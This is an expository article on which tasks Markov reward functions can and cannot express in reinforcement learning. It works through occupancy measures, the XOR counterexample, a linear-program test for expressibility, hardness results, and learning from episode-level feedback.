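# What Markov reward functions cannot express, and what changes when a learner sees only the final return

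## Rewards, returns and what it means to express a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Whoever sets the task must express it through the rewards, and in the standard setting the reward at each step may depend only on what happens at that step. Some tasks cannot be expressed in this format. Related research studies agents that receive a single number at the end instead of a reward after each step.

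### A robot with two rooms

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a start state and a discount factor. It contains no reward. It is called a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Take a cleaning robot with two states, the dock and the floor. In either state it can stay or switch to the other one, and switching always works. It starts at the dock. The discount factor, written γ, is one half: a reward one step from now counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. (Values such as 0.9 or 0.99 are more usual, but one half keeps the arithmetic short.)

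A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state. The robot has four memoryless policies that involve no chance, one for each pairing of an action at the dock with an action on the floor. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as "dock, switch, floor, stay, floor, stay, ...".

A Markov reward function assigns a number to each step based only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. Suppose the robot gets 4 for every step it stays on the floor, because then it cleans, −1 for every switch in either direction, and 0 for every step it stays at the dock. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. If the robot goes to the floor and stays there, its return is −1 + 4/2 + 4/4 + 4/8 + … = 3. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state. Nothing is random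 here, so each of the four policies has a value equal to its return. If the wheels sometimes slipped, the value would be an average over the possible runs.

Rewards could also depend on the entire history so far. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defend their focus on Markov rewards partly by arguing that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that a general history-dependent reward may not be reasonable to learn.

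### Policy value as a dot product

There is a second way to compute a policy's value, and it explains most of what Markov rewards cannot do. Count how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, and give a visit at step t the weight γᵗ. The result is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. This is the policy's visitation vector, which much of the literature calls its occupancy measure:

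d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, one can group the terms of the expected return by state–action pair instead of by time step. With Σₛₐ for a sum over all such pairs,

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σₛₐ R(s, a) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = Σₛₐ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

The last expression is the dot product of the visitation vector d and the reward vector R, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It depends on the policy only through d and on the reward function only through R. If the reward also depends on the next state, we can average over the possible next states to get R(s, a) without changing any policy's value. The numbers for the robot are as follows.

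| | Stay at dock | Leave dock | Stay on floor | Leave floor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 | |
| Never leave the dock | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the floor and stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shuttle back and forth | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2 |

The four policies give only three rows of visits because two of them share the first row. Those two differ only in what the robot would do on the floor, which it never reaches because it never leaves the dock. They therefore have the same value under every Markov reward function, so a designer cannot use rewards to express that one is good and the other bad.

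Policies that involve chance can be treated the same way. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at each step at the dock to decide whether to leave, and stays on the floor once there. This policy's visitation vector is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which is one third of the first policy's vector plus two thirds of the second's. Its value is therefore one third of 0 plus two thirds of 3, which is 2. The same weights apply whatever the rewards are, so no Markov reward function can make the coin-tossing policy strictly better than both of the policies it mixes.

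Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that in any finite environment, the visitation vectors of all memoryless policies fill a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner is the vector of a deterministic policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, the shape lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For the robot, that is two dimensions, and the shape is a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. A reward function acts on the triangle as a linear function, so its highest value is always at a corner (or, in case of a tie, along a whole edge or across the whole triangle).

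*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) defines the same discounted visit counts for policies that take the past into account. The derivation above also holds for policies with memory, so the value of any policy under a Markov reward function depends only on its visit counts.

### From numbers to goals

A reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Adding 7 to every reward in the robot's table raises every policy value by 14, and multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the values by ten. Neither change affects the ranking of the policies. Adding a constant preserves the ranking here only because the robot's runs never end. In a maze where a run stops at the exit, an extra 7 per step would reward the agent for delaying its exit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating reward numbers as the syntax of a goal and the preference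 over behaviour they express as its meaning. On this view, two reward functions that rank behaviour the same way express the same goal.

To ask whether rewards can express a task, we need a way to define the task without mentioning rewards. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever rewards she gives him. They consider three forms the task might take: a set of acceptable policies, with all others counted as bad; an ordering of policies, possibly with ties and some pairs left unranked; or an ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. A reward function expresses the task if the values it gives to policies, or the returns it gives to trajectories, satisfy exactly the comparisons Alice demands.

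A reward function can express a set of acceptable policies in a loose or a strict sense. The loose sense requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one. The strict sense also requires the acceptable policies to tie for the highest value. Suppose Alice accepts staying at the dock and going to the floor to clean, and objects only to shuttling. The rewards in the table give the acceptable policies values of 0 and 3 and shuttling a value of −2, which satisfies only the loose sense. Changing the reward for staying at the dock to 1.5 per step gives both acceptable policies a value of 3, which satisfies the strict sense too. In some environments, however, a set of policies can be expressed in the loose sense by a suitable reward function but not in the strict sense by any.

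These definitions rest on debatable choices. Abel and colleagues compare policies only by their value from the start state, treat the discount factor as part of the environment, and consider only deterministic policies without memory. Different choices can change whether a reward function can express a particular task, so a theorem that a goal "has no reward function" may not hold under other definitions.

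### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers now call the reward hypothesis, and Michael Littman took it up in 2017. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as holding that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. Much of the field takes this for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among three dogmas that have shaped modern work.

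The hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute because it leaves open what a goal is, whether the reward may depend on the past, and what would count as thinking of a goal well. Under the previous section's definitions, with Markov rewards, it is false, because no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. Bowling and colleagues instead ask which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

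People often confuse the reward hypothesis with a later, more ambitious claim. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals can be written as rewards, while the later one is about where abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence come from. The later hypothesis could be true even if many goals had no reward function, provided that some reward in a rich enough environment required all those abilities. Conversely, every goal might have a reward function even if maximising it were a poor route to intelligence. A task that no reward function can express is therefore evidence against the reward hypothesis but has little bearing on the later one.

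Bowling and colleagues cite a premise that would connect the two subjects, John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and all goals can be expressed as rewards, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Both claims can also be challenged on the assumption that reward is one number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note that the wording of the 2021 hypothesis leaves open whether reward is a scalar, but that its proponents elsewhere define it as one. They argue that an agent with several conflicting objectives needs several numbers.

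### What the objective is, and what the learner sees

So far the rewards have arrived one step at a time. Many learners instead get a single number when the run is over, and descriptions of this situation tend to confuse two separate questions. The first is what the objective is, which may be a sum of step rewards or any function of the whole trajectory. The second is what the learner observes, which may be each step's reward or only one final number. Either kind of objective can go with either kind of observation, and a driving test under two different marking rules gives an example of each combination.

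| Objective | Feedback after every step | One result at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of step rewards | The examiner deducts fixed points for each fault and calls out every deduction. | The examiner deducts the same points in silence and reads out the total. |
| Any function of the whole drive | Three faults mean failure, and after each manoeuvre the examiner announces any change in the verdict. | Three faults mean failure, and the examiner announces only "pass" or "fail". |

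Under the first rule, hearing only the total doesn't change which drives are better. The total is the same sum whether or not the candidate hears its parts, so the policy values and the ranking of policies are also the same. But the candidate has less information to learn from. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study this case. After each episode, the learner knows which states it visited, which actions it took there and the sum of the rewards. In general, it can't recover the step rewards from that sum. For example, a robot that leaves the dock, spends one step on the floor and receives a total of 3 can't tell whether the two rewards were −1 and 4 or 0 and 3. Each episode does give the learner one linear equation in the unknown rewards, since the dot product of the visit counts and the rewards equals the total. The learner can therefore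 estimate the rewards from many episodes, though this takes some extra data.

Under the three-fault rule, the objective itself is different. The first two faults carry no penalty and the third fails the candidate, so the penalty for a fault depends on what came before. If the state describes only the car and the road, no Markov reward function can express this penalty, but a history-dependent reward can. In the general method given by Bowling and colleagues, u is the score of the drive so far, and the reward after each step is the change in u. These rewards add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel. If failure counts as −1, the examiner announces 0, 0 and −1 at the three faults. The candidate then has feedback at every step, but the objective is still not a sum of Markov rewards.

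The field's vocabulary makes the two questions easy to confuse. Efroni and colleagues use "trajectory feedback" to mean the sum of hidden step rewards. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) uses the same phrase for a score that may be any function of the trajectory, and further assumes that underlying step rewards exist and approximately add up to that score. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) also starts from a reward on the entire trajectory, which the learner sees as a grade on a scale with several levels. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues use a single bit, "good" or "bad", in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), arguing that people can judge a complete drive more easily than each moment of it.

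Feedback can also fall between a reward at every step and a single return at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du and Mannor, 2025) divides an episode into segments and gives the learner a result at the end of each. With one segment, the learner sees only the return, and with as many segments as steps, it sees every reward. A Markov reward function can still express the objective when the only nonzero reward comes at the end, as when a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move.

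### Rewards as hints

The chess program also shows why designers add rewards that are not part of the task. An agent rewarded only at checkmate may take a very long time to learn what helps, so designers are tempted to add small rewards for capturing pieces. Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg with distinguishing reward that defines the task from reward that lays out "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn the task quickly. They study only the first role, so their results concern which policies a reward function ranks highest, not how long a learner needs to find them.

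Hints can go wrong because the same number can serve both roles at once. Suppose the robot is slow to discover the floor and its designer adds a bonus of 3 for leaving the dock. Going to the floor and staying there is now worth 6 and remains the best policy. But shuttling rises from −2 to 2 and beats staying at the dock, which is still worth 0, so the hint has changed the ordering of the policies. With a bonus of 18, shuttling is worth 22 and cleaning 21, so a robot that maximises this reward perfectly will never clean the floor.

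## Tasks that no Markov reward function can express, and how to test for them

If the cleaning robot never leaves the dock, its designer cannot use rewards to favour one way of behaving on the floor over another. Abel and colleagues show that rewards can also fail when the agent visits every state. They give an algorithm that either finds a reward function for a task or determines that none exists.

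### What the rewards must achieve

Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. A reward function expresses a set in the loose sense if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every other policy, and in the strict sense if the acceptable policies also have equal value.

Abel and colleagues call the strict sense "equal" realisation and the loose sense "range" realisation. They treat the strict sense as standard because it amounts to a policy ordering with only two ranks.

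They motivate the orderings with a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever. A policy ordering can rank those two. A trajectory ordering can describe a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

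The analysis assumes that rewards are Markov and deterministic, policies are deterministic, there are finitely many states and actions, Alice cannot adjust the discount factor, rewards serve only to define the task, and comparisons use value (or return) from the start state.

The last assumption still allows Alice to care about the average value over several starting points. She can add a new start state from which every action leads to each of them with the right probability. The calculations also depend on a seventh, unstated condition, that Alice knows the transition probabilities, because every policy value depends on them.

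### A theorem about pairs

The central result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of the three forms of task, there is at least one environment with a task that no Markov reward function expresses. The theorem does not rule out environments in which every task has a reward function.

In some finite environments, Markov rewards can express every set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the theorem when they say informally that, "for any" finite environment, there is some set of acceptable policies that Markov rewards cannot express. Suppose an environment has a single state and five actions, all of which lead back to that state. A deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever, so there are five policies. Alice can express any set of acceptable policies, in the strict sense, by giving a reward of 1 for each action she accepts and 0 for the rest. She can also produce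 any ranking of the five policies by giving each action a different reward.

Some trajectory orderings cannot be expressed even there. Suppose Alice prefers the two-step trajectories "a₁ then a₂" and "a₂ then a₁" to both "a₁ twice" and "a₂ twice". If the actions have rewards r₁ and r₂, the returns of the two mixed trajectories add up to (1 + γ)(r₁ + r₂), and the returns of the two repetitive ones have the same sum. The mixed trajectories therefore cannot both have higher returns than both repetitive ones.

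### A difference that never shows

One of the two counterexamples in Abel and colleagues' paper works like the robot at the dock. It has two states, left and right. The agent starts on the left, and if it takes action a₂ there, it never reaches the right. Alice accepts only the policy that takes a₂ on the left and a₁ on the right, but no Markov reward function can rank that policy above the one that takes a₂ in both states.

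This failure is mild, because nobody watching the two policies run could tell them apart. An axiom proposed by Silviu Pitis, which Abel and colleagues cite, rules out such preferences. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) also sets them aside, by calling a task consistent only if no acceptable policy shares its visitation vector with an unacceptable one. The obstacle also disappears if the agent has some chance of starting on the right, because its behavior there then affects the policy's value.

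### Using each action in exactly one state

The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. It also has two states and two actions, but now both actions take the agent to the other state, so it alternates between left and right whatever it does. Alice wants it to use each action in exactly one of the states. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ on the left and a₂ on the right, and V₁₂ is its value. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. The task is called XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

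The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the right at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The discounted visits to the left state add up to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and those to the right state to γ/(1 − γ²). If the two actions earn x₁ and x₂ on the left and y₁ and y₂ on the right, the value of the policy that takes aᵢ on the left and aⱼ on the right is

Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Each value is a contribution from the left plus a contribution from the right, and neither depends on the other. The two policies that Alice rejects use each of the four contributions once between them, and so do the two that she accepts. Hence

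V₁₁ + V₂₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + γy₁ + γy₂) / (1 − γ²) = V₁₂ + V₂₁

for every choice of the four rewards. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ both had higher values than π₁₁ and π₂₂, the sum on the right would have to exceed the sum on the left. The task therefore has no reward function even in the loose sense. If Alice insists on the strict sense and makes π₁₂ and π₂₁ optimal, the other two policies become optimal as well.

Whether an action on the right is good depends on what the agent did on the left, but the action's reward does not. A memory of the last action would solve this problem, as would a score for the whole trajectory. Miura observes that such tasks violate the independence axiom, one of the classical conditions on rational preference.

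The same identity restricts policy orderings. Four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but rewards in this environment can produce only eight of them. Once Alice decides which action earns more on the left and which earns more on the right, she has fixed the best and worst policies and can choose only the order of the middle two.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, used a computer to count the orderings that rewards can produce in a similar environment, and found 12 of the 24. In that environment, a₁ always leads to the left state and a₂ to the right, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is one half. The four values satisfy V₁₁ + V₂₂ = (3V₁₂ + V₂₁)/2, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ again cannot both rank above the other two policies, or both below them. This accounts for eight of the twelve missing orderings.

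### Changing the transitions or the discount factor

Alice could not express the XOR task even if she were free to change where the actions lead in the alternating environment, or how heavily to discount. Proposition 4.2 in Abel and colleagues' paper shows that for some tasks no combination of transitions and rewards works, and for some no combination of discount factor and rewards works. Their example for both is XOR.

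The identity V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ fails for some transitions, such as those in the environment of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, so the general argument uses the policy-improvement theorem instead. By this standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy that is suboptimal from some state can be improved by changing its action in a single state. The new policy does at least as well from every state and better from at least one.

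Suppose that some rewards made π₁₂ and π₂₁ both better than π₁₁ and π₂₂. Every finite environment has a deterministic policy that is optimal from all states. This policy has the highest value from the start state, so it must be π₁₂ or π₂₁, say π₁₂. If π₂₁ is not optimal from every state, then changing its action in some single state gives a policy whose value from the start state is at least as high. But that policy is π₁₁ or π₂₂, and both are supposed to be worse. If π₂₁ is optimal from every state, then both actions are optimal in both states, and all four policies have the same value. Both cases contradict the assumption, whatever the transitions and the discount factor.

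The argument extends to larger tasks. Abel and colleagues prove in their paper's appendix that if a reward function can express a set of acceptable policies, any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the set. XOR fails this requirement because its two acceptable policies differ in both states.

Markov reward functions also cannot express some tasks that sound ordinary. Suppose an agent moves about a grid, its state is its position, and Alice wants it always to move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. Any two of them differ in every square, so if the grid has more than one square, changing one into another a square at a time means passing through policies that are not acceptable.

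Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a shorter proof for the strict sense, in which the acceptable policies must be exactly the optimal ones. Leaving aside states that the agent never visits, each state has a fixed set of best actions under a Markov reward function, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these sets. If "always up" and "always left" are both optimal, then "up" and "left" are both among the best actions in every square, so a policy that switches between them is optimal too.

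Passing the one-change-at-a-time test does not guarantee that a reward function can express a set of policies. Any set with a single policy passes, including the one in the unreachable-state example, which no reward function can express.

### Better than the rest, but not equally good

The alternating environment also shows the difference between the two senses in which rewards can express a set of acceptable policies. Suppose Alice rejects only π₂₂, the policy that takes a₂ in both states. The strict sense requires V₁₁, V₁₂ and V₂₁ to be equal. The identity then gives V₂₂ the same value, so π₂₂ is also optimal.

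The task is expressible in the loose sense. If a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₂ earns 0 in both states, and γ is one half, the values of π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so all three acceptable policies have higher values than the unacceptable one. This example proves Proposition 3.1 in Abel and colleagues' paper, that some sets are expressible only in the loose sense.

The loose sense has a practical drawback. A learner that maximises these rewards will end up with π₁₁, although Alice was indifferent among three policies. If the learner stops short of the best policy, Alice is guaranteed to accept the resulting policy only if its value is above 0.

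### What is always possible

Alice can always make one particular policy optimal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues do this by giving a reward of 0 for every action that the policy takes and −1 for every other action. The policy then earns 0, which no policy can exceed, and a deterministic policy that takes any other action in a state it reaches earns less. Alice can set this reward without knowing the transition probabilities.

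The recipe makes the chosen policy optimal in every environment, but a policy that differs from it only in states that are never reached will be optimal too. This is why Alice failed in the unreachable-state example, even though she accepted only one deterministic policy. The policy she rejected departs from the accepted one only in a state that it never reaches, so it never incurs the penalty. Uniqueness also fails for policies that involve chance. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would have to be optimal as well.

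If a task is defined narrowly as the choice of one deterministic memoryless policy, rewards can express every task. Skalse and Abate consider the question in this form rather trivial. They object that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment such as robotics, so rewards must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. The recipe does not help with this, because it ranks policies by their discounted number of deviations. A robot that takes ten harmless detours scores worse than one that deviates only once, at the time of the first detour, and falls down the stairs. The recipe also requires the designer to list the right action in every state, and a designer who can do that could program the robot to follow the list.

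### Finding the rewards with a linear program

For tasks between these extremes, Alice needs a test. Abel and colleagues' test uses the fact that a policy's value is the dot product of its visitation vector and the reward vector. Once she has computed the visitation vectors, each comparison between two policies becomes a linear condition on the unknown rewards. Maximising a linear quantity subject to such conditions is called a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

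For a set of acceptable policies in the strict sense, the procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the visitation vector of every acceptable policy.
2. List the fringe, which consists of all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state, and compute their visitation vectors too.
3. Write down the conditions. All acceptable policies must have equal values, and each fringe policy must fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
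4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. If it is zero, no Markov reward function does.

The margin is needed because a linear program cannot directly handle "strictly greater than". Without it, setting all rewards to zero would satisfy the conditions even though every policy would tie. The rewards should also have fixed bounds, since multiplying them all by a thousand would otherwise multiply the margin by a thousand.

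The fringe saves a great deal of work. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbours that differ in one state. (Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. That leaves out a factor for the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.)

Comparing the acceptable policies with only the fringe is enough, again because of policy improvement. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. If the rewards satisfy the conditions, the optimal policy must be acceptable. Otherwise, improving an acceptable policy to the optimum would lead through the fringe, where values are lower. The path from the unacceptable policy therefore enters the acceptable set, and the last policy before it enters belongs to the fringe.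 Values never fall along the path, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one.

The procedure for the loose sense drops the equalities and compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. For policy and trajectory orderings, the program has one condition for each comparison Alice makes.

### The linear program applied to XOR

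With γ equal to one half, the discounted visits in the alternating environment are 4/3 on the left and 2/3 on the right.

| Policy | a₁ on the left | a₂ on the left | a₁ on the right | a₂ on the right | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | acceptable |
| π₂₁ | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | acceptable |
| π₁₁ | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | fringe |
| π₂₂ | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | fringe |

Both unacceptable policies are in the fringe, because each differs from π₁₂ in one state. The conditions are

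V₁₂ = V₂₁, so (4/3)x₁ + (2/3)y₂ = (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)y₁

V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂, so ε ≤ (2/3)(y₂ − y₁)

V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂, so ε ≤ (4/3)(x₁ − x₂)

Rearranging the equality gives (4/3)(x₁ − x₂) = (2/3)(y₁ − y₂). The last condition therefore becomes ε ≤ (2/3)(y₁ − y₂), whose right-hand side is the negative of the one in the previous bound. Adding the two bounds gives 2ε ≤ 0. The largest possible margin is zero, which Alice can reach by making all four rewards equal, so the procedure correctly reports that the task has no Markov reward function.

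If Alice had accepted only π₁₁, the fringe would have been π₁₂ and π₂₁. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the best solution gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states, and the margin is 2/3. The program does not compare π₁₁ with π₂₂, but π₂₂ has a value of 0, so it still ranks below π₁₁.

Miura states the test for the loose sense geometrically. Each policy's visitation vector is a point, and the acceptable and unacceptable groups of points each have a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. A single reward function and a threshold can separate the two groups exactly when the hulls do not touch. In the XOR task, the hulls are line segments that form the diagonals of a rectangle and cross at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3).

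Two thresholds can express this task, although a single one cannot. In Miura's solution, γ is 0.9, a₂ earns 1 and a₁ earns 0. The values of π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ are then 0, about 4.7, about 5.3 and 10, so requiring a value of at least 2 and at most 8 selects exactly the two acceptable policies. The upper limit works like a second reward function with the signs reversed, and the agent must satisfy both requirements instead of maximising one number. Miura proves that every consistent set of deterministic policies has a solution of this kind, using at most one reward function for each unacceptable policy.

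A margin of zero can be informative for a designer. In a 2022 summary of their work, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel and colleagues suggest using the algorithms to detect when the state description leaves out something the task requires. In the grid, position alone is not enough for "always move in the same direction", and a designer can use the test to find this out before training an agent.

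### What "polynomial time" covers

By Theorem 4.3, the procedure runs in polynomial time for all three forms of task, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input includes Alice's task written out as a list. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the one-sentence task "never take action 4 in state 10" becomes a list of 786,432 acceptable policies. The list can have up to |A|^|S| entries, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

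For policy orderings, Abel and colleagues estimate that the time needed to solve the linear program grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so a million comparisons would take on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. The result is useful when the task can be listed briefly, as with a few acceptable policies or a few dozen comparisons, but it does not provide a fast way to turn a sentence describing a task into rewards.

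The theorem also requires that rewards can take infinitely many values. With only finitely many, the problem can become NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. Theorem 4.5 proves this for policy orderings, using rewards of 0 and 1 that depend only on the next state.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to each of a set of variables so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause requires either that at least one of three variables is true or that at least one of three is false. In the corresponding environment, the agent makes a single choice and reaches a final state, whose reward of 1 or 0 represents "true" or "false".

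Two reference actions each lead to a different final state. Alice ranks one action above the other, which forces the rewards of their final states to be 1 and 0. For each variable, another action leads with equal probability to a state for the variable and a state for its negation. Alice ranks this action strictly between the references, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. For each clause, an action leads with equal probability to the states of its three variables. Ranking it above the lower reference forces at least one of those states to have a reward of 1, and ranking it below the upper reference forces at least one to have a reward of 0. Suitable rewards therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

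If Alice could also use a reward of one half, she could satisfy all the comparisons at once by giving it to every state except the two references. The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from restricting rewards to 0 and 1.

Reward design can also be hard when the designer wants to stay close to an existing reward function. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) considers this problem for a designer who wants the agent to adopt an admissible policy. Finding even an approximately best modification is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues' linear program avoids this problem because Alice designs the reward function from scratch and has no reason to prefer one that works over another.

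### One reward function for several environments

Designers often want an agent to work in environments they have not seen. If Alice can list the possible environments, and they all share the same states and actions, she can combine the conditions from each into one linear program. Solving it gives a single reward function that expresses the task in every environment, if one exists.

A single reward function that works in every environment may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable one of its own (Theorem 4.7). The proof uses three states and two actions. From the start state, both actions lead to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. After that, in the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it between s₁ and s₂. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice accepts the policies that take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment such a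 policy settles in s₁, so she can reward s₁ and penalise s₂. In the second it settles in s₂, so she has to do the opposite.

This proof relies on the assumption that rewards depend on the state alone. If rewards may also depend on the action, Alice can express her task in both environments by giving 0 for a₁ in s₁, 0 for a₂ in s₂, 0 for both actions in the start state and −1 for everything else. However, Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise for rewards that depend on actions.

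Such a conflict is not hard to construct for policy orderings. Suppose an agent that enters s₁ or s₂ stays there forever. In the first environment, a₁ leads from the start to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. In the second, the destinations are swapped. Alice wants policies that start with a₁ to rank above those that start with a₂ when both play a₁ in s₁, and below them when both play a₂ in s₁. All the policies act the same way in s₂. In the first environment, only policies that start with a₁ reach s₁, so a₁ must earn more reward in s₁ than a₂ does. In the second, only policies that start with a₂ reach s₁, so a₂ must earn more reward there. Each environment has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in both.

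Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. This is true for tasks that compare several policies, because the comparisons can depend on where each action leads. It is not true in general, because the recipe for a single policy works without that knowledge.

A related problem arises when a learner infers rewards from what a teacher shows it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where the result depends on which one is used for teaching. Even unlimited feedback in the first leaves several reward functions possible, some of which fail in the second. Teaching in the second recovers a reward that works in both. The result also depended on layout in a test with 200 randomly sampled layouts. Unlike in Theorem 4.7, a suitable reward function does exist here, but the learner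 cannot identify it from the first environment alone.

### How common are inexpressible tasks?

The counterexamples are tiny, and Abel and colleagues chose them because no Markov reward function can express them, so they also measured how often this is true of random tasks. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each, once for the strict sense and once for the loose one. In the default setup, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions that stayed the same from task to task, and Alice accepted two of the 81 possible deterministic policies.

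The researchers then varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the unpredictability of the transitions, and the spread of the acceptable policies. They controlled the spread by starting from one random policy and building the others from it, tossing a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to change the action there.

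In nearly all settings, there were some tasks that no reward function could express, so such tasks also occur outside specially constructed cases. Many tasks were expressible in the loose sense but not the strict one. The expressible share fell as Alice accepted more policies, and fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more spread out. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends probably depend on the environments they used.

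Spread affects expressibility because two acceptable policies that differ in two or more states can never form an expressible set by themselves. Such a set lacks the intermediate policies needed to get from one to the other by changing the action in one state at a time. Of the 80 policies that Alice could pair with a given one in the default environment, only eight differ from it in exactly one state.

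These figures describe random lists of policies, but people do not choose their goals at random. A goal such as "keep the floor clean" produces a highly structured set of acceptable policies, which may be much easier or much harder to express than a random set of the same size. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all the tasks one could list, but random sampling cannot show how common they are among tasks that people want done.

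A last experiment tested whether an agent can learn from rewards that the linear program produces. It used a well-known textbook grid, four squares by three, with one wall, a goal and a fire. When the agent tries to move, it slips with probability 0.35 and moves at a right angle to the intended direction, with either side equally likely. Alice accepts two policies, both extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire never risks slipping into it. It tries to move at a right angle to the direction it needs and waits for a slip to carry it forward.

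The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure 50 times. They compared the designed rewards with the usual ones, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, by measuring how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of Alice's two acceptable policies. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed rewards, but with the usual ones it settled slightly below a perfect match.

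The comparison favours the designed rewards by construction, because they incorporate everything Alice knew when she wrote down the two policies, and success is measured by agreement with those same policies. Abel and colleagues say neither objective is necessarily better. An agent with the usual rewards weighs the risk of the fire against the delay in reaching the goal, and takes a somewhat riskier route than Alice would accept.

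## The conditions a preference must meet to be a sum of rewards

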